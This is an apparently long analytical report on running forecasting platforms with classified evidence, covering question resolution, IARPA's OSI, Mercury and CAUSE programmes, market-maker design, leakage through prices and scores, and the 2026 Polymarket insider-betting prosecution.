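The organisers should name the resolver and the evidence before the question opens, so that nobody can choose sources after seeing which answer each one supports. Doing so also shows when nobody can settle a question, for instance because the named official lacks access to the relevant reports. The ICPM did part of this by listing its news sources in advance. For Country Z, the organisers could also specify a particular agency's annual assessment of chemical weapons, the level of confidence that counts as a yes, and the finding that counts as a no. If the assessment supported neither, the resolver would void the question. The suggestion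 to name a classified document is an inference.

The resolver should also not see the forecasts, because a well-known price could influence a close decision. Lehner and his colleagues prevented this by giving raters only a list of events. The organisers of a classified market could remove the prices from each closed question and give it to someone who does not trade on it. The agencies' own estimates would be harder to hide, because the report containing the evidence may also repeat last year's forecast. An assistant with the same access could extract the relevant passages, but might choose them badly.

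Two people should judge each question separately. If one misreads a definition, their disagreement will reveal it, and a third person can then decide. Academic researchers have done this, but there is no public record of the ICPM doing so. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a study by Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters were unreliable at applying the US intelligence community's standards to its reports, and that at least three were needed to assess quality reliably. Judging a report's quality is a vaguer task than deciding whether an event occurred, so two people may be enough for a well-written question.

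Need-to-know rules will limit how many people can serve as judges. Stastny and Lehner found only five readers for their 41 reports, and a question about one informant's claims may have fewer. In that case the organisers could follow Mandel and Barnes and have a second person judge a sample of the questions, which would at least show how often judges disagree. They should also check whether the two judges have separate evidence. If both rely on an informant who is wrong 10 percent of the time, they can agree on every question and still be wrong on 10 percent of them.

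The judges should record their reasons in a file with the same classification as the evidence, listing the reports they used, the definition that decided the case and any disagreement. Without this file, later reviewers cannot tell a sound ruling from a guess or learn why a question was void. For example, readers cannot tell whether Stastny and Lehner's two unresolved questions failed because of their wording or the evidence. The ICPM may have kept such files, but this is an inference.

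Finally, there should be a rule for later corrections, because secret evidence often arrives late. Suppose the resolver decides in February that Country Z had not made the agent, and a defector proves in October that it had made 12 kilograms by the deadline. A forecaster who said 80 percent has a score of 0.64 but should have 0.04. The ICPM's published wording refers to reporting at the time of the event and has no procedure for reopening a question.

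One solution is to allow corrections for a fixed period, say two years, and to apply the same standard of proof to changes from no to yes and from yes to no. Market organisers may not want to take back points that traders have already spent, so they could leave those balances alone and correct only the record that researchers use to measure accuracy. This too is inference, although researchers have benefited from waiting. Raters in a study by Lehner and his co-authors judged the 2007 Iraq estimate in November 2010, more than a year after the forecast period had ended.

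### When an agency judges its own estimate

The agency with the best evidence about a secret is often the one that made the estimate. It then has a conflict of interest in deciding the answer, because its analysts would like to have been right and its managers may have told ministers that the estimate was correct.

But the agency can get the answer wrong without being dishonest. Suppose its analysts mistake a pesticide factory in Country Z for a nerve agent laboratory. They forecast a 90 percent chance that the laboratory will reach ten kilograms, and a year later, interpreting the same pictures the same way, they conclude that it has. Their Brier score is 0.01, while a sceptic in another agency who said 20 percent gets 0.64. If the question had been resolved correctly, the analysts would have scored 0.81 and the sceptic 0.04.

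On the ICPM, the organisations that had written the reports could edit the study's questions, but the administrators decided the answers, so no organisation ruled on its own estimates. The administrators had a different interest, because they ran the market whose accuracy the study was measuring. IARPA, which had helped to launch the market, also paid for the study, and Lehner joined the agency after completing the work. None of this is evidence of bias, but outsiders could easily have checked some of the rulings to reduce the concern.

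The Canadian study went further by taking its outcomes from the two experts outside the division that had produced the forecasts. That division was Alan Barnes's own, and his co-author Mandel wrote in *Policy Options* that the research grew out of Barnes's quality control. Barnes also decided which analysts counted as senior and reviewed the ratings of how difficult and important the forecasts were. Few agencies have tried anything similar. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) notes that most intelligence organisations do not proactively track their forecasting accuracy.

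A reasonable arrangement, though again an inference, would be for the estimating agency to supply and explain its evidence and for judges from another agency to decide the answer. The judges would need access to the raw reporting as well as the finished analysis, because otherwise they would simply be endorsing the first agency's interpretation.

For some secrets, no second agency will have enough access. The organisers could then let the estimating agency decide the answer, but mark those questions and publish the scores for them separately, at whatever level of classification the scores require. If an agency did much better on questions it had judged itself, someone should investigate, although the agency might simply know those subjects better.

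An agency may also claim that its forecast helped prevent an event. In a paper from Mitre, analysts objected that policymakers sometimes prevent an event because of a forecast, and that it is rarely known whether they did. Suppose an agency puts the chance of an attack on an embassy at 80 percent, the government closes the embassy and no attack follows. The question "Will there be an attack?" resolves as no, and the forecast scores 0.64. The resolver should not change the answer to reward a useful warning, but can record the closure in the file so that anyone reviewing the agency's scores can exclude the case.

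## IARPA programmes that used restricted data or a separate scoring body

On the ICPM and in ACE, people forecast one question at a time and a resolver decided each answer. IARPA also funded computer systems that automatically issued warnings of protests, disease outbreaks and cyber-attacks, sometimes dozens a day. The outcomes were lists of events, so scorers had to match warnings to events before they could score them.

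In the Open Source Indicators programme (OSI), the forecasters' data and the outcomes were both public. Forecasters in the Mercury programme used intercepted communications. In CAUSE, a programme on cyber-attacks, the forecasters worked mostly from public data, but the outcomes were recorded in companies' private security logs.

### Open Source Indicators and the Gold Standard Report

OSI ran from April 2012 to April 2015, according to IARPA. One of its three lead contractors was Virginia Tech, whose EMBERS system used tweets, news, blogs, food prices and exchange rates. From November 2012, EMBERS emailed IARPA and Mitre about 40 warnings a day, mostly of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. Each warning gave a probability and the predicted date, city, type of protester and reason for the protest. The date of the email was the official forecast date, so the team could not backdate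 a warning.

Mitre's analysts surveyed newspapers and compiled the Gold Standard Report, a monthly catalogue of protests with the same four details and the date each was reported. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) stated in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* that they took no part in this work. The forecasters did see the answers afterwards. Under the plan in IARPA's *OSI Overview Briefing*, teams would get a list of the previous year's events at the start and a new list every month. They would send warnings from month 5 and be scored from month 9.

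Under the matching rules described by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a warning could match an event only if it arrived before the newspaper report, named the right country and predicted a date within seven days of the true one. An optional, stricter rule required the predicted and actual cities to be within 300 km of each other. Each permitted pair of warning and event got a quality score from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for the date, the location, the type of event and the population taking part. Every month, an algorithm chose the set of pairs with the highest total quality, using each warning and each event only once.

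Recall was the share of events that had a matching warning, and precision was the share of warnings that matched an event. The probability score was one minus the Brier score, so higher was better. A warning counted as correct if it matched any event.

The looser rules gave credit for poor matches. For example, EMBERS might give a 90 percent chance of a violent protest by teachers over wages in the capital on 18 February, and two days later farmers in another state might march peacefully about energy prices. The warning would get 0.71 for the date, a third of a point for the country, a third for predicting some kind of unrest, and nothing for the population, or about 1.4 out of 4. If the algorithm found no better match for either the warning or the event, it would pair them, and the warning would get a probability score of 0.99.

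Most real matches were much closer than that, with an average quality of 3.4 by month 36. But a simple model that issued warnings at the same rate as events had occurred over the past three months also did well. EMBERS beat it by about 0.4 points under the looser rules and by 1.0 under the 300 km rule, so the size of its lead depended heavily on how strictly the scorers defined a match.

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reported that by month 36 the system had beaten IARPA's targets for precision, probability score and lead time (9.8 days against 7). It narrowly missed the targets for quality (3.4 against 3.5) and recall (79 percent against 80). The team sent its warnings in advance and Mitre decided what had happened, so these figures are better evidence than a developer's test on old data. But lead time was the gap between the warning and the newspaper report,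 so a warning sent the day after a protest could still count if no newspaper had covered the protest yet.

The team trained EMBERS on past Gold Standard Reports, so it was not fully independent of the answer key and was partly predicting what Mitre's analysts would catalogue. When a model could not predict a detail, the system filled in the one most common in past reports, and it sometimes replaced an improbable city with a more usual one nearby. In Argentina and Chile, mothers of people who disappeared under the military dictatorships protest on a fixed day of the week. Muthiah and colleagues expected EMBERS to forecast small, regular events like these if the report included them. But if the newspapers ignored such a protest, a correct warning about it would count as a false alarm.

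The team did not report how often two Mitre analysts would have catalogued an event in the same way. It said that compiling the catalogue took more human work than any other part of the project and that it was looking for ways to automate the job. Automation could weaken the separation between forecaster and scorer. In March 2015 EMBERS missed a sudden rise in protests in Brazil, and the team partly blamed its date-reading software, which it had adapted from Spanish to Portuguese. If the same software had also compiled the catalogue, some of those protests might have been missing from both the forecasts and the catalogue, and nobody would have noticed the failure.

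Scoring rules can also affect how teams build their models. According to *Pachinko Prediction* (2018), a later paper on forecasting from social media, many OSI models predicted only whether an event would happen on a given day, probably because of IARPA's evaluation method. EMBERS attached probabilities to its final warnings, but some of the models feeding into it gave only a yes or a no, with no indication of confidence.

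### Mercury and its public contest

Mercury's forecasters worked with secret evidence. IARPA's public summary, *Mercury*, notes that little research existed on whether foreign signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic signals, could be used to forecast events accurately and early. IARPA wanted automated systems that used this intelligence to forecast military and terrorist activity, political crises and disease outbreaks in Arabic-speaking countries. The programme was due to run from January 2016 to January 2019, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts Mercury Program funding opportunity*, and bidders had to submit security information to be considered in the first round.

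In The Cipher Brief's interview *predictive analytics a new tool for the intelligence community*, Mercury's manager, Kristen Jordan, described the programme as a follow-on to OSI and said its models needed a large amount of data on real events for training. Every forecast would have an audit trail listing the signals behind it. For example, the system might warn of an outbreak if people in an area stopped moving around and hospital activity increased.

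Published descriptions of IARPA's Mercury programme leave out who compiled the list of events, how warnings were matched to them and how accurate the forecasts were. Protests and outbreaks usually become public, so IARPA could have scored many of the forecasts against open records without revealing any intercepts, but this is an inference. The audit trails for the forecasts would presumably have been classified.

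IARPA also ran the Mercury Challenge, in which engineers and data scientists from companies and universities used public data to forecast military activity, infectious disease and non-violent unrest in the Middle East and North Africa. ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Seeks Automated Event Forecasting Tech via 'Mercury Challenge'* reported that the contest had three scoring periods, offered prizes of up to $100,000 and based scores partly on event type, location and lead time. These criteria resemble OSI's. IARPA does not seem to have published a comparison of the contest with the classified programme.

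### CAUSE and the companies' attack records

Of the three programmes, CAUSE had the outcomes most like answers to classified questions. Companies rarely publish lists of attacks on their networks, so the teams could check their warnings only against records that companies had agreed to supply. As far as published accounts show, these records were commercially confidential rather than classified.

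IARPA described its plan to prospective bidders in the slides *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015). Companies in one or more US business sectors would provide the data. At the start, a government team would give the forecasters a list of attacks from the previous 6 to 18 months, then send new records every month. The forecasters would begin sending warnings in month 6, and scoring would start in month 12.

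The planned quality score was similar to OSI's, with up to one point each for the type of attack, the attacker, the target and the time. Because companies often discover an attack long after it happens, IARPA added a measure called utility time, which ran from the warning to the attack itself. In an example from the slides, attackers strike a business on 4 August, and an incident report follows on 10 August:

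| Warning sent | Probability given | Lead time before the report | Utility time before the attack | Probability score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 25% | 9 days | 3 days | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 3 August | 40% | 7 days | 1 day | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| 6 August | 75% | 4 days | 0 days | 0.94 | 3.67 |

The last warning has the best probability and quality scores, although the forecaster sent it two days after the attack. It might still help a company that had not noticed the intrusion, but it is a detection rather than a forecast. The plan also set a first-phase target of 2.4 for the average probability score, although the formula on the slides cannot give more than 1.

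Two teams later described the data they received. *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looked for mentions of software vulnerabilities on hacker forums and marketplaces. The team had more than 500 records of attempted attacks from the logs of two companies, a defence firm they called Armstrong and a financial firm they called Dexter. Each record included the type of attack, when it happened, when it was reported and the target's industry. Goyal, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks*, also had data from two companies, which they called OrgA and OrgB.

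The code names hid the companies from readers, so outsiders cannot check the outcomes. The teams may have known the real names, since the warnings from DARKMENTION specified a target organisation.

Teams received the records late. IARPA (2015) had told bidders that the test team would add each month's attacks to the records, releasing a draft about two weeks after the month ended. Even on that schedule, a team forecasting on 14 March would have records only up to 31 January, six weeks earlier. Goyal and colleagues confirmed that the programme released records monthly, but Almukaynizi and colleagues described getting them "once every few months". Goyal's team had to estimate the number of attacks in the missing weeks before it could forecast the following month, and any error in the estimate would carry over into the forecast.

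The data also had gaps. Dexter's records of visits to malicious websites ended before the test period began, so Almukaynizi and colleagues could not test their forecasts of those visits. They tested on only four weeks of Dexter's other records, from July 2016, and the programme was not going to provide any more data from the company. The records of OrgA and OrgB ran from July 2017 to January 2018, so at least one of them was probably not Dexter. A team that had trained its system on one company's attacks could be unable to test it once that company's records stopped.

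The two teams also matched warnings to attacks differently. Goyal and colleagues required a warning to fall within 0.875 days of the recorded event for malware on a company's computers, 1.375 days for malicious emails and 1.625 days for malicious websites. Their algorithm chose the pairs with the highest total quality. Almukaynizi and colleagues required the same type of attack on the same day, and chose pairs to maximise lead time. They reported that DARKMENTION's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 45 percent higher than that of simpler models for one company and 57 percent higher for the other. The team ran this test itself because the official evaluations combined the warnings of several models and covered earlier periods. The two teams' scores are not comparable.

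IARPA planned to give the forecasters companies' internal data in the second phase. In January 2015 it had not yet settled on a "protected enclave", a secure environment for that data. The logs that might contain early signs of an attack could also contain the record of the attack, so it would presumably be sensible for the company to give forecasters only the logs recorded before each forecast.

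The companies did not know all the answers either. Their records came from antivirus programs, intrusion detectors and similar products, so switching products could change the number of recorded attacks even if the attackers did nothing new. Software also misses attacks. IARPA's slides cited a 2014 report by the telecoms company Verizon, according to which outsiders told the victims about more than 75 percent of data breaches. If a company's software catches six out of ten attacks and a forecasting system sends ten correct warnings, on average only six would match a recorded attack, and the scorers would count the other four as false alarms.

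## Choosing who may forecast

In CAUSE, companies gave their attack records to a few research teams under contract. An organiser who wants forecasts from people has more choice and can admit only cleared staff, anyone, or both groups on separate parallel platforms.

Cleared staff can use secret reporting and answer questions whose wording is secret. Samotin and colleagues also pointed out that a closed platform can limit its users to people with relevant professional experience and is harder for hostile governments to manipulate. An unclassified platform can recruit far more people, and officials can share its forecasts across government more easily. With two platforms, the organiser can put each question where it fits, but both need funding, and people who could use either have to divide their time.

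### How access shrinks a crowd

Only several hundred of the ICPM's thousands of users were regulars, and they presumably didn't all answer every question. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports on two play-money markets that the Good Judgment Project ran in ACE's third year, with 664 and 679 traders. The median question attracted 80 traders in the first and 74 in the second, or 11 to 12 percent. If 500 regular ICPM users had chosen questions the same way, a typical question would have had 55 to 60 traders.

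Need-to-know rules further reduce the number of eligible forecasters. Stastny and Lehner had only five readers for their reports, and 16 of the 99 questions had just one. Those readers were estimating what the reports implied, but an organiser looking for forecasters with the same access would face the same shortage. Atanasov and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, put the minimum at roughly five to ten forecasters per question. No question in Stastny and Lehner's study had that many readers.

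How much accuracy a small crowd loses depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If each person's forecast is typically off by 20 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of four forecasts is off by about 10 points and the average of 60 by less than 3. But people who all rely on one secret report share its errors. If those errors alone would put each forecast off by 10 points, and independent individual errors bring the total to 20, the average of four is off by about 13 points and the average of 60 by about 10. Adding readers of the same report soon stops helping, but adding an outsider with different evidence might still help.

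Clearance rules also don't determine which eligible staff take part. The ICPM's users were volunteers, and one official told Samotin and her co-authors that many analysts took part because they enjoyed it. Another had seen the users as bored people without a real job. The only analyst who has read a crucial report may be too busy to trade, so a classified market's price can fail to reflect information that an eligible trader has. Samotin and her co-authors suggested that the agencies could study which of their staff were most likely to take part. Several officials wanted any forecast in an intelligence report to come with a description of who had made it.

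A small crowd can forecast well if the organisers choose its members by their record. In ACE's fourth year, Atanasov and colleagues compared 122 traders picked for their earlier results with 404 others, and the picked group's average error score was 20 percent lower. In team polls, 139 picked forecasters beat 430 others by 23 percent. Random pairs of the picked teams, each with 24 to 28 people, also did better than all 430.

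Those forecasters were unusually active, answering more than 70 percent of the questions on average, and the project had selected them as the top 2 percent of a much larger pool. The same cut applied to 500 regular ICPM users would leave ten people. Agencies could probably identify their best forecasters more reliably with a poll than with a market. Among ordinary participants, one year's ranking correlated with the next at 0.38 in the polls and 0.20 in the markets, where a single large bet can determine a trader's ranking for the year.

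### Thin markets and the automated market maker

In an ordinary exchange, which economists call a continuous double auction, traders deal with one another. If one person offers to sell at 60, no trade happens until somebody agrees to buy at that price. This works badly when few people are interested in a question, because a trader with good information may find nobody to trade with, and the price stays where it was.

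The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative in which traders deal with a program, the automated market maker, that will always quote a price. If traders have bought *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, a yes share that pays $100 in play money costs

100 × e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

where *b* is a number that the organiser chooses. The Good Judgment Project set it at 250. A new question with two possible answers started at $50, and someone who bought 100 yes shares raised the price to $59.87, paying about $55 a share on average.

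The value of *b* determines how much influence one person has. The project gave each trader $10,000 to start. The table uses the formula to show what happens if a trader spends all of it on yes shares in a new question.

| *b* | Price after the purchase | Most the market maker can lose on the question |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $93 | $3,466 |
| 100 | $82 | $6,931 |
| 250 | $66 | $17,329 |

The market maker's losses are in play money, so they cost the organiser nothing. But with *b* at 250, even a trader who is certain of the answer cannot alone raise the price above $66, and moving it to $90 takes about $40,000, the starting balance of four people. On a question that only four cleared people could answer, the price might stay too close to $50. A lower *b* would fix that, but it would also let one mistaken trader swing the price. There is some evidence that prices were too close to 50 percent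 even with 122 good traders. Atanasov and colleagues found that making those prices more extreme afterwards improved their average score from 0.173 to 0.161.

These scores use an older version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, it gives twice the usual version's score.

The same researchers ran what they believed was the first large randomised comparison of the two designs. In ACE's third year, they randomly assigned traders to one of the two markets and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The market with the automated market maker had an average score of 0.211, 14 percent better than the double auction's 0.245 (lower is better). If the designs were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 40.

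The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life, and had almost caught up by the time questions closed. This fits Hanson's theory. However, the link with the number of traders was weak, and traders chose their own questions, so the unpopular ones may have differed in other ways. A question restricted by need to know might never attract 100 traders, and the experiment did not include markets as small as such restrictions could produce. Organisers can also avoid the problem by running a poll, which needs no trading partners. In ACE's fourth year, team polls and markets with an automated market maker were statistically tied.

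### What officials preferred

Samotin and her co-authors asked officials whether future forecasting platforms should be classified, unclassified or both. The question was part of a study mainly about why the intelligence agencies had not adopted crowd forecasting. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the researchers held 25 structured half-hour interviews with people who had produced or used intelligence analysis. The interviewees were anonymous and had spent a median of 12 years in government, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser.

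Of the 18 who gave an opinion, 15 wanted an unclassified platform, and six of those also wanted a classified one. The other three wanted only a classified platform. An unclassified platform could run over an ordinary internet connection and still admit only officials, or officials and allies.

One official who wanted only a classified platform feared that an unclassified one could cause leaks. Another, who supported having both, expected the unclassified platform to attract more participants and so make the market more valid. A third preferred an unclassified platform and worried that a classified market would be too "myopic". An official who suggested a phone app for entering forecasts recognised that it could work only on an unclassified system.

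All the interviewees liked inviting allies and partners, mostly because people from other countries would have different assumptions and blind spots. Nine named the Five Eyes countries and four named NATO. One thought that collaboration would probably work only on an unclassified platform, and another suggested that a non-governmental organisation could host it. Including allies would be hard in a market on a US classified network.

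The interviews are better evidence of officials' reasons than of how many officials hold each view. Among the 12 who wanted just one kind of platform, a split of nine to three or wider would occur about one time in seven even if officials in general were evenly divided. The researchers had found most of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own academic contacts, and acknowledged that the group was probably unrepresentative. Horowitz had published research with the Good Judgment team, whose forecasters worked without clearances.

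Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended running two platforms.

### How a price gives away a secret

Traders on a market like the ICPM can keep their sources to themselves, but the price can still reveal secret information. Suppose the price implies a 20 percent chance that Country Z's laboratory has made its nerve agent. Three analysts who have read an informant's report buy heavily, and the price rises to 80 percent. Several hundred other users now know that someone has strong evidence, although they have no need to know it. If they know that only one agency has sources in Country Z, they can also guess where the evidence came from.

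Companies have had the same problem. Atanasov and colleagues quoted Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on why the company stopped one of its internal markets. The subjects it most wanted forecasts on were so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider", which could have broken insider trading rules.

An automated market maker makes the leak more precise, because anyone who knows the formula and sees the price history can calculate the size of each trade. A move from $50 to $59.87, for example, can only come from a trade of 100 shares. The viewer learns how confident the trader was as well as which way she bet.

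Organisers could publish prices late or not at all, but traders need a current price to trade. A poll's combined forecast is easier to keep secret, because the poll can work well without showing it to participants. Atanasov and colleagues suggested using polls, or small groups of proven forecasters, when the outcome is confidential. An organiser could also bar people who have read the most sensitive reports, but that would remove much of the reason to have a classified platform.

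Running public and classified platforms side by side creates another risk. If the public forecast is 20 percent and the classified forecast on the same question is 70 percent, anyone who sees both can infer that the secret evidence points to yes. The organiser would have to protect the classified forecast as carefully as the reports behind it, even when the question is public.

### What a list of questions reveals

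The questions on a public platform can also reveal sensitive information, even if each looks harmless. Suppose an agency posts five questions about Country V in one month, covering rail traffic on a northern line, a general's attendance at a parade, repairs to a port, a scientific conference and the local price of fuel. None mentions a missile, but the places are all near the same test site and the questions all close by 1 March. Country V's officials could conclude that someone expects a launch there in February. They could learn almost as much from a burst of questions after a quiet year, or from a question that the agency posted and then withdrew.

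Making the questions more useful can increase this risk. Two of the officials interviewed by Samotin and her co-authors wanted questions that reflected the government's priorities. One suggested taking them from the National Security Strategy, which is public, so the questions would reveal little. The other suggested using the tasks set by the National Security Council, which would reveal much more.

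An organiser could hide the real questions among decoys, but forecasters would have to answer those too. A crowd that can answer 150 questions a year, about the most IARPA posed in ACE, could answer only 30 real ones if each came with four decoys. Asking the same questions about many countries on a fixed schedule would take less extra work, and it would hide the agency's concerns because the list would stay the same when they changed. Forecasters would still spend time on countries that nobody was worried about, but those answers might help measure their accuracy.

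### Bets on secret military operations

In 2026 prosecutors accused Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces master sergeant, of profiting from a US raid he had helped to plan. The raid captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January that year. According to the indictment described in Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026), in the week before the raid he placed 13 bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events. He staked about $33,000 on outcomes such as Maduro's removal and gained about $410,000.

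The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel to win $400K Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the soldier bet on Maduro's removal mostly on the night of 2 January, hours before the raid. Polymarket said it had found someone trading on classified information and alerted the Justice Department, which announced charges in April. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, filed a civil complaint at the same time.

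Before the raid, the market's estimate of the chance that Maduro would lose power rose from 7 to 38 percent in under two hours without any news to explain it, according to Peter Burns's opinion article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Precision-Guided Predictions*. Burns calculated that the jump could have given Maduro's guards 40 minutes to move him, but offered no evidence that they were watching the market. The article also does not establish how much of the rise came from one trader.

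Even an unreliable signal could have been useful to them. Suppose the chance of a raid on any given night is 1 percent, and a jump like this comes before 80 percent of raids but also occurs on 2 percent of ordinary nights. After a jump, the chance of a raid would be 0.008 / 0.0278, or about 29 percent. That would probably be reason enough to move a president to another house for the night, since doing so takes little effort.

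Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. In October his lawyers asked the court to dismiss charges, arguing that his bets were gambling and not "swaps", financial contracts covered by US commodities law. At the hearing, Judge Margaret Garnett described the alleged misuse of official secrets as the core of the case and the swap as "just part of it" (Fisher 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*).

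She refused to dismiss the charges on 26 October. Prosecutors had argued that holders of Venezuelan debt or firms in the country's oil trade could use such contracts to hedge against losses, according to the law firm Steptoe's account of the ruling, *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). She left that dispute for the trial, but accepted that military plans can be government property under the wire fraud law because much of their value to the government lies in their secrecy.

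The defence also argued that Van Dyke never disclosed anything. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reported that the judge suggested disclosure may well have occurred, and that she cited published reports that foreign adversaries study prediction markets for signs of US plans. On that view, a trade can reveal a secret even if the trader tells nobody, which may matter more to forecasting platforms than the definition of a swap.

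As of early December 2026, the trial was due to begin on December 7. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reported that prosecutors expected Van Dyke to claim that such trading was common among military personnel, and had asked the judge to restrict evidence for that claim. The judge said other people's conduct was irrelevant unless he could at least show that he knew of it and had been told it was legal. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that he was also contesting the decision to try him in New York. The CFTC's case is on hold until the criminal case ends.

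According to Burns, Israeli prosecutors brought a similar case in February 2026, charging an army reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on the timing of Israeli strikes on Iran. The bets allegedly won $150,000 on four military developments. Neither defendant had been convicted when Burns wrote.

Published reports name no defendants for other suspicious trades. Burns described 12 new Polymarket accounts that made $330,000 from the first airstrike on Iran. An AFP report carried in Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită* gave a figure of about $1.2 million for several accounts that bet on the date of the first US strikes only hours beforehand. The two figures may cover different accounts. Well-timed bets by new accounts are suspicious, but some people who bet on war every day will be right by luck.

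### Rules for people who know the answer

Polymarket already requires its users to agree not to trade on inside information. Around the time of the April charges, the White House warned its staff not to bet on government information. Commodities law bars federal employees from trading on non-public information from their jobs. It also bars anyone from misappropriating federal information to trade on it, which could cover contractors. According to Legal 500, a contracting company could face a civil case for supervising its staff poorly.

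Burns thought the Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act of 2026, a bill that would punish public officials for enriching themselves this way, would leave the intelligence risk in place. He proposed adding prediction markets to the nondisclosure agreement that cleared staff sign and requiring clearance applicants to declare large accounts. He also wrote that officials could legally profit from such bets, but the October ruling makes that doubtful.

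Most of these rules are about money, so it is unclear how far they apply to a forecasting website that pays nothing. A forecast on such a site can still reveal a classified result. Suppose the public forecast is 40 percent that Model M will pass a threshold in a secret government test, and an official who has read the result enters 97 percent. Readers who know where she works can infer the answer. An organiser can ban forecasts by anyone who has seen the result, but if she normally answers every question on the site and skips only this one, readers can still guess that she has seen it.

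## Scoring forecasts and giving feedback without revealing the answer

When a question closes, the organisers of a forecasting platform normally publish the answer and everyone's scores. If the answer is classified, the scores may reveal it, and they may also be wrong because the resolver sees only part of the truth.

### How a resolver's blind spots change the scores

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that Country Z's laboratory has made its nerve agent by the deadline. If it has, the resolver finds enough evidence to rule yes 60 percent of the time. If it has not, she rules yes 5 percent of the time, perhaps because an informant lied. The probability that the question resolves yes is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5 percent.

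A forecaster who knows the true chance is 30 percent and reports it has an expected Brier score of 0.215 × 0.49 + 0.785 × 0.09 = 0.176. Reporting 21.5 percent, the chance that the question resolves yes, gives a better expected score of 0.169. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but it now rewards predicting the resolver's answer. To get the best score, a forecaster has to consider how good the agency's sources are as well as what Country Z is doing.

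The difference is small, but over 100 independent questions like this one, the forecaster who always reports 21.5 percent would finish ahead about five times in six. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) covers the more general problem that errors in the data used to check forecasts can put the wrong forecaster first.

People who see the ruling should not treat it as the truth either. The chance that the agent exists is 84 percent (0.18 / 0.215) after a yes and still 15 percent (0.12 / 0.785) after a no. The ruling is in effect a proxy for the hidden fact, so the formula for proxy questions converts a crowd forecast of 21.5 percent for a yes ruling back into a 30 percent chance that the agent exists.

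Organisers who know the resolver's error rates can correct the scores themselves, using a method from *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018). They replace each score with one that, on average, equals the score the forecaster would have received against the true answers. Let *A* be her Brier score if the event happened and *B* her score if it did not. In this example, the corrected scores are:

- after a yes ruling, (0.95*A* − 0.40*B*) / 0.55
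- after a no ruling, (0.60*B* − 0.05*A*) / 0.55

The forecaster who says 30 percent now gets 0.781 after a yes and 0.054 after a no. Her expected score is 0.210, the same as if the resolver never made a mistake. The forecaster who says 21.5 percent expects 0.217, so the honest forecast again has the better expected score.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose the organisers assume that the resolver detects 60 percent of real events when she actually detects 80 percent. The question then resolves yes 27.5 percent of the time, and a forecast of 41 percent gets the best corrected score on average. Without the correction, the best forecast would be 27.5 percent, which is much closer to the true probability. An agency can estimate its error rates only from old cases in which the facts eventually came out, so it may often do better to leave the scores uncorrected.

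### The bias from voiding

The ICPM's administrators could void a controversial question, so that nobody gained or lost. Voiding distorts the record, though, if questions are harder to settle when the event happened than when it didn't, or the reverse.

Suppose that the events described in 30 of 100 questions really happened. The resolver voids half of those questions because the evidence is murky, and a tenth of the other 70. Of the 78 questions left to score, 15, or 19 percent, resolved yes. A forecaster who gave every question a 30 percent chance was perfectly calibrated, but she appears to have overestimated how often the events happen by about half. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.167, against 0.155 for someone who always said 19 percent. Without the voids, she would have had the better score, 0.210 against 0.222.

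The bias can also go the other way, because it is often hard to prove that something did not happen. If the resolver voided half of the false questions and a tenth of the true ones, 27 of the 62 scored answers (44 percent) would be yes, and the same forecaster would appear complacent.

Voiding a question can also hint at its answer, as official silence can. In the first example, 15 of the 22 voided questions were about real events, so a reader who learns that a question is void should raise her estimate that the event is real from 30 to 68 percent.

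Organisers could reduce the bias by asking the resolver for a probability when she can't decide, and scoring each forecast by its squared distance from that number. If her probabilities are well calibrated, forecasters still do best by reporting the true chance. Mandel and Barnes similarly gave unclear outcomes fixed values between 0 and 1, but fixed values don't ensure that reporting the true chance scores best. No published account describes an agency asking its resolvers for probabilities.

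### How a score reveals the answer

The score on a single forecast reveals the answer unless the forecast was 50 percent. A forecast of 90 percent, for example, scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Giving forecasters only a combined score can still reveal the answers. Suppose a forecaster gave one question 90 percent and another 70 percent, and the organisers tell her only the total. It is 0.10 if both answers were yes, 0.50 if only the first was, 0.90 if only the second was, and 1.30 if neither was. Each total is different, so she can work out both answers.

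Someone who wants the answers can choose forecasts that let them work out more answers from the total score. Changing an answer from no to yes raises the total by 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the forecast. Forecasts of 45, 40, 30 and 10 percent would not look suspicious, but yes answers to those questions add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so each of the 16 possible sets of answers produces a different total. A total of 1.0625 can only mean that the 40 and 30 percent questions resolved yes and the other two resolved no.

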